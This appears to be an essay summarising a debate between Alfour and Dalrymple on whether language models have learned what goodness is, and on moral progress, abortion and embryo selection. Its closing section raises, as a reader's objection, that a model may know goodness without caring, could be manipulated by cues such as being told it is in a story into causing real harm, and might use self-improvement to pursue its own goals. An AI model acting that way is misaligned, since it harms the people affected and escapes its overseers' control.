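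*How hard a problem is alignment?* notes that much of the progress in alignment has come in the last four or five years, as the field expanded and focused on language models. Researchers still disagree widely about how hard the rest will be. This fits Alfour's description of alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", or not yet a science. He told Greenberg that researchers have no agreed vocabulary, no objective measure of progress and no way to tell which of two methods is better.

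## What he thinks moral knowledge and moral progress are

Alfour thinks ethics, like alignment research, is not yet a science, but Dalrymple thinks language models have recently learned what goodness is. In *Dialogue*, they debated whether goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because of how the world is structured. Numbers are a likely example, since any creature that keeps track of things would find them useful. If goodness is also a natural abstraction, a capable enough AI could discover it even if people never do.

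### Whether models have learned what goodness is

Dalrymple places the discovery somewhere between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He thinks models changed suddenly in that period, from copying people's values to understanding the idea behind them.

He has changed his mind twice about how intelligence relates to morality. Until 2012 he believed that a mind better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at morality. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, later helped persuade him that strategic skill could develop without morality. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct their inconsistencies, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. This change probably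 explains much of the sharp drop in his estimate of extinction risk.

He doesn't claim that models always behave well. A student who understands differentiation can still get an exam question wrong, but she makes different mistakes from someone who has only memorised the rules, and practice is more likely to help her.

He is less clear about what he means by goodness. He says it often conflicts with being a nice assistant, for example when the user is wrong. He describes its simplest form as a process with four stages: relaxing one's preferences in order to listen, absorbing the new information, settling on a plan and acting on it. He compares this to the Carnot cycle, the ideal cycle of a heat engine. But a careful burglar could go through the same four stages, so they aren't enough to make a decision good.

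Alfour argues that neither humans nor models have discovered such a concept. Many different ways of acting lead to good results, depending on the circumstances and people's resources. He thinks these ways are very hard to combine and sees no sign that they converge on one pattern.

A reader of the exchange suggested a way to test this. When users asked in Russian, early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes gave Russia's position on the war in Ukraine and were more moralistic about drug use. This suggests that a model may learn what each culture calls good without learning anything more general. Those models were weaker than the ones Dalrymple has in mind, so the test doesn't refute him, but researchers could repeat it with newer models.

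Alfour also thinks Dalrymple relies on the wrong kind of evidence, which is that Claude seems to have a strong sense of morality in conversation. Alfour answered that most of what people know about goodness is in how they have built their societies, and that most individuals would do terrible things if they had a lot of power.

He had made a related point in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, a November 2023 essay listed in *Deontology*, an index of writing about moral rules on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that civilisation depends on people following shared rules even when this is unpleasant. For example, defence lawyers should argue as hard as they can even for clients they believe are guilty, because the judge then hears the best case for each side. Alfour also writes that people who are honest only when it hurts nobody are not really honest.

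Several readers replied that he had confused being nice with agreeing, since a lawyer can oppose a colleague courteously. That is a fair criticism of the title, but the example still supports his reply to Dalrymple. Someone who knew nothing about courts might think the lawyer was helping a criminal escape justice. Her conduct makes sense only because it is other people's job to prosecute and judge.

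### Abortion and embryo selection

Dalrymple tried to answer two of the questions that Alfour had set him, on abortion and embryo selection.

He said that a fetus gradually gains moral importance as it develops, and that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks but is extremely serious once the fetus could survive outside the womb. He called these moral truths and separated them from policy, because he thinks restricting access to abortion tends not to produce the results people want.

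Alfour disagreed with both ends of this scale. Many people think abortion has moral weight even in the first weeks, and he would dislike their view counting for almost nothing. He also doubted that survival outside the womb makes such a difference, since most babies would die without someone to care for them. If a machine could keep a three-month fetus alive and someone was willing to run it, he was not sure the moral question would change much.

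Dalrymple replied that people may treat early abortion as very serious in their own case, but not in other people's. He also insisted that incubation technology does change the question, and said this was why abortion became a big issue when it did.

Dalrymple condemned any embryo selection programme that forces people to take part, and any that shrinks the gene pool, even if it raises average genetic quality. He approved of giving parents voluntary options that add to the gene pool, though he could see a case for waiting until society can guarantee everyone a basic standard of living.

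Alfour thinks coercion matters more than the size of the gene pool, which depends almost entirely on how it is measured. If parents eliminated one rare variant of a gene and made ten other uncommon variants more common, the gene pool would shrink by a count of variants, but it might grow by a measure of how evenly they are spread. His main concern is that people would have to trust whoever chose the criteria for future humans' genes. He also thinks it is very hard to consent fully to changing oneself, and here all of humanity would be changing itself.

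Alfour and Dalrymple agreed that coercion is wrong, but neither persuaded the other about the first weeks of pregnancy or about survival outside the womb. Their disagreement counts against the idea that the answers are already obvious to people who think carefully. It doesn't show that there are no answers, and it is little evidence about models, because neither of them asked one. Alfour found problems with Dalrymple's answers without giving a full answer of his own, which is consistent with his view that nobody has one.

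### Staying close to what people can check

Dalrymple said his confidence in a natural abstraction of good had returned over the previous year because he had been talking to language models about it. He admitted this would have made him suspicious in 2024. Alfour said he had expected it to happen.

In Alfour's view, people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with. If they see one thing follow another often enough, they start to expect the second after the first, whatever they believe. Someone who has to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden will develop a taste in them. People also begin to imagine how their regular companions would react to an idea, even if those companions are stupid. He thinks this happens to everybody, however clever or detached they are.

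Dalrymple agreed that it happens, but said models adapt to their users much faster than users adapt to them. He compares the answers of different models and tries the same model with different standing instructions. In late 2024 he stopped using models for a week and talked to people before deciding whether to continue. He said he would have stayed away from models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgement.

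These precautions can expose one model's quirks, but they are less useful against errors that models share, and models from different companies learn from much of the same writing. Still, Alfour's argument only gives a reason Dalrymple might be wrong, and it applies to Alfour too, since he has spent years working with people who think AI will probably be disastrous. He said he would be more impressed if someone put models in many real moral situations and recorded whether they acted well.

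He also distrusts abstract thinking in general. He believes people can reason for only a few steps before they need to check their ideas against the world. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 35%.

Alfour thinks that waiting for contrary evidence will not solve this. Evidence is rarely decisive, and someone can usually save a theory by adding a small exception to it. Ten independent exceptions, each of which may or may not hold, produce 1,024 versions of the theory, too many for anyone to track. The correct theory may not be among them, because inventing a good alternative is the hardest part. Alfour has met many communists and libertarians who sincerely said they would change their minds if the evidence went against them. He thinks both groups are wrong and that neither is likely to find out by waiting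 for such evidence.

Dalrymple replied that he doesn't trust long chains of argument either. He looks for separate support for each step, and thinks that ideas are also grounded when they explain one another well. In a crossword, for example, a doubtful answer becomes more convincing when several others cross it. But this requires some independence between the clues, because someone who got every answer from the same unreliable friend could fill in a grid that fitted together perfectly and was wrong.

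Dalrymple also thought that people who keep exploring will converge, wherever they start. Alfour said this was false within a human lifetime, since many great thinkers explored all their lives and did not converge. Dalrymple replied that he wasn't talking about the human scale, which makes his claim hard to use in decisions about AI now.

### Changing a few knobs at once

Alfour's remedy is to "change a few knobs at once". He wants people to imagine worlds that differ from the present one in only one or two ways, and to reform institutions in equally small steps. When people imagine larger changes, he thinks their conclusions reflect their own psychology more than what would happen. He believes small steps could still transform society if people took them quickly. If humanity slowed AI down for 20 years, he would use the time to build institutions that could make small changes quickly.

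He and Dalrymple disagreed, for example, about using models to treat mental illness. Dalrymple expects people to recognise some models as safe and effective treatments within a few years. Alfour worries that if people hand over their decisions because models do better on today's measures, they will never learn things about goodness that they could have learned by deciding for themselves. Dalrymple didn't want humanity to hand over its decisions either. He suggested that some people of good character and sound mental health should stay uninfluenced by models, to help judge any ideas of goodness the models propose.

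Dalrymple liked the rule as a way for groups to act, but not as a way to understand a period when many things are changing at once. He said people then need to consider very different explanations just to keep up. He also saw no conflict between the rule and building a superintelligence. He thought a good one might well choose Alfour's gradual path, because it lets people give informed consent to each change. Alfour replied that the trouble comes earlier, because companies are already making more powerful systems without people's consent, and Dalrymple answered that it is too late to stop.

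Alfour's rule is hard to apply because nobody has said how to count the knobs. Giving women the vote, for example, changed one line of the law but a great deal of social life. The rule also counts against some of his own arguments. A superintelligence taking the future away from humanity and people trusting each other with cheap nuclear devices are both a long way from the present. He could reasonably reply that uncertainty about distant outcomes is a reason not to gamble on them, but that doesn't support confident predictions of disaster.

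### Integrals and unsolved conjectures

Dalrymple asked what Alfour would expect to see if morality were a natural concept that was slightly too hard for humans. He suggested comparing it with integrals, which mathematicians use to find, for example, the area under a curve. The basic idea is simple, but people have to learn many unrelated tricks to calculate integrals, and the tricks don't always work. Dalrymple would still expect aliens to have mostly the same tricks.

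Alfour said that if morality were like this, people would have a standard definition of it, would have solved whole classes of moral problems, and would know which tools to use on which problems. Dalrymple answered that people have solved a good deal. He mentioned the school of thought behind *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker's 2011 book on the decline of violence, and gave three examples: rights to life and property, the rule of law, and animal welfare, which neuroscience has helped advance.

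Alfour was not convinced. Rights to life and property have so many qualifications that he thinks people don't really understand them, and the rule of law developed gradually without a formal theory. Dalrymple pointed out that mathematicians knew the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. This is a good reply because it shows people can have real but partial knowledge of something they can't yet define.

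Alfour then compared morality to unsolved conjectures in mathematics. Science is far better than it was a thousand years ago, so if people still can't solve a problem, he takes this as considerable evidence about what kind of problem it is. But the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, went unproved from 1859 until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that month, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Long failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved.

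It doesn't follow that AI will soon solve ethics. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a proof-checking language and its library of mathematics, certified this proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one has a similar way to check an argument about abortion. Most moral questions are open-ended, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

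Some parts of moral disputes may still be open to proof. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) agrees with Alfour that people must solve ethics to reach the best possible future. One of its examples is the feeling that an enormous population of slightly happy people would not be especially good. It suggests that researchers might prove that this feeling comes from scope insensitivity (reacting in much the same way to a thousand people as to a million) and that scope insensitivity contradicts people's other values. Such a proof would be valuable, but people would still have to decide which of the conflicting values to give up.

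Dalrymple also thinks science has used the wrong methods for morality. It relies on repeatable conditions and observation from outside, whereas moral questions involve understanding other people from the inside. He believes models are better than most humans at simulating what other people experience. Alfour accepted that models have some advantages, but said that discovering human values would take experiments, on both people and models, that nobody has performed.

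### What moral progress would look like

The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) divides the subject into two questions: what would count as moral progress, and whether anything has met that standard. Alfour offered Dalrymple several answers to the first:

- People reliably solve coordination problems, in which a group does worse than it could because its members cannot settle on a joint course of action. He thinks today's democracies fail at this in ways that voting theory can describe.
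- They learn how to bring up children so that they thrive, including the right balance of punishment and encouragement.
- They settle some old dilemmas, such as those over abortion, euthanasia, redistribution and prison, and the solutions become common knowledge.
- They find a standard way to break morality into parts, which clears up much of the confusion and makes sense to most moral experts.
- They write moral guidelines that fit human psychology well enough to work without relying on guilt and peer pressure.

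Alfour thinks people lack most of this because psychology, education research and the study of public policy have largely failed. He also suspects that "morality" is several separate subjects, such as how to make decisions and how to know what is true, which humans may bundle together simply because of how their brains work.

*Whither Moral Progress?* raises a problem with measuring moral progress by looking back. If moral opinions drifted at random, people would still find that earlier generations disagreed with them, and could mistake the drift for steady improvement. Dalrymple's historical examples are open to this objection. Some of Alfour's marks of progress are less open to it, because people can check whether a group has carried out a plan or whether children are healthy without asking if their ancestors would have approved.

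Several of his marks could also appear without any moral progress, so they are more convincing together than separately. A cartel solves a coordination problem for its members at the expense of its customers. Effective propaganda could make a whole country agree about euthanasia, and Alfour himself specified that agreement must not come from mass delusion caused by language models.

Dalrymple said he and Alfour agreed that citizens need ways to take part in public decisions, especially about the future, that are much faster and fuller than voting. He predicted that much of the confusion about morality, including the classic dilemmas, will largely have dissolved by 2032, though the answers will take longer to reach everybody. He expects people to learn how to keep moral behaviour stable without retribution or guilt. These predictions overlap with Alfour's list, so by 2032 the two should have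 some agreed ways to tell who was right.

Alfour called it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on a prediction about a world that differs from today's in so many ways. He thinks morality has instead declined recently, citing the shift from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 to widespread cynicism about moral progress. But people can become more cynical while treating each other better, so this shift is weak evidence of moral decline.

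They also agreed that a solution probably starts with coordination problems. Dalrymple proposed starting with the problem of arranging meetings between several people, because little is at stake and a good method would spread quickly. Alfour recommended two projects, Microcommit and Torchbearer Community. Dalrymple objected that these tend to assume everyone should coordinate to slow AI down, which he opposes.

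### Careful reasoning as the only real progress

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks careful philosophical reasoning is the only true form of moral progress. He asks how anyone could know that a moral change was an improvement if it came about another way. He suspects that most such changes come from competition for status, which exaggerates arbitrary parts of human motivation.

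His question is hard for Alfour to answer. A city could try a new way of teaching and find that children became more obedient, but nobody could learn from the trial whether obedience was good for them. Alfour would expect a long philosophical argument to stop matching reality after a few steps. Philosophers have also reasoned carefully for more than two thousand years without agreeing on what makes an action right.

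One critic told Wei Dai that moral questions have no correct answers because their terms are too vague. "How many people live in Sweden?" is also vague, since the answer depends on exactly where the border runs and when a fetus becomes a person, but people can agree on reasonable definitions and then count. The critic thought people could never do this for "What should our values be?", because they would first have to agree on what "should" means. He would accept that a question allows progress only if aliens from different civilisations would reliably give the same answer without communicating, and he thought moral questions fail this test.

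Wei Dai found this view plausible but far from certain, and said that settling it would take careful philosophy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* also recommends uncertainty for now, since every proposed theory of what moral claims are rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments. If the critic is right, Dalrymple's natural abstraction does not exist. Alfour could still hope for better schools and fairer ways of making decisions, but people would have to choose what counts as better.

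### Knowing what is good without caring

One reader objected that even if Dalrymple is right about what models have learned, a model may know what is good and not care. Con artists often understand honesty very well. Developers also want models that can imitate bad characters, which helps with tasks such as predicting what an attacker will do. The reader thought that models behave well by default, but that they judge their situation from cues that other people can manipulate. A model might therefore do real harm because someone had persuaded it that it was acting in a story.

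The reader added that a group of well-meaning models can still cause harm. For example, a purchasing agent's good intentions toward its customer will not stop it from sending money to a fraudulent seller's agent.

Dalrymple partly accepts the first point and expects freer self-improvement to fix the problem. But a model that understood goodness without caring about it might use the same freedom to become better at achieving its goals.
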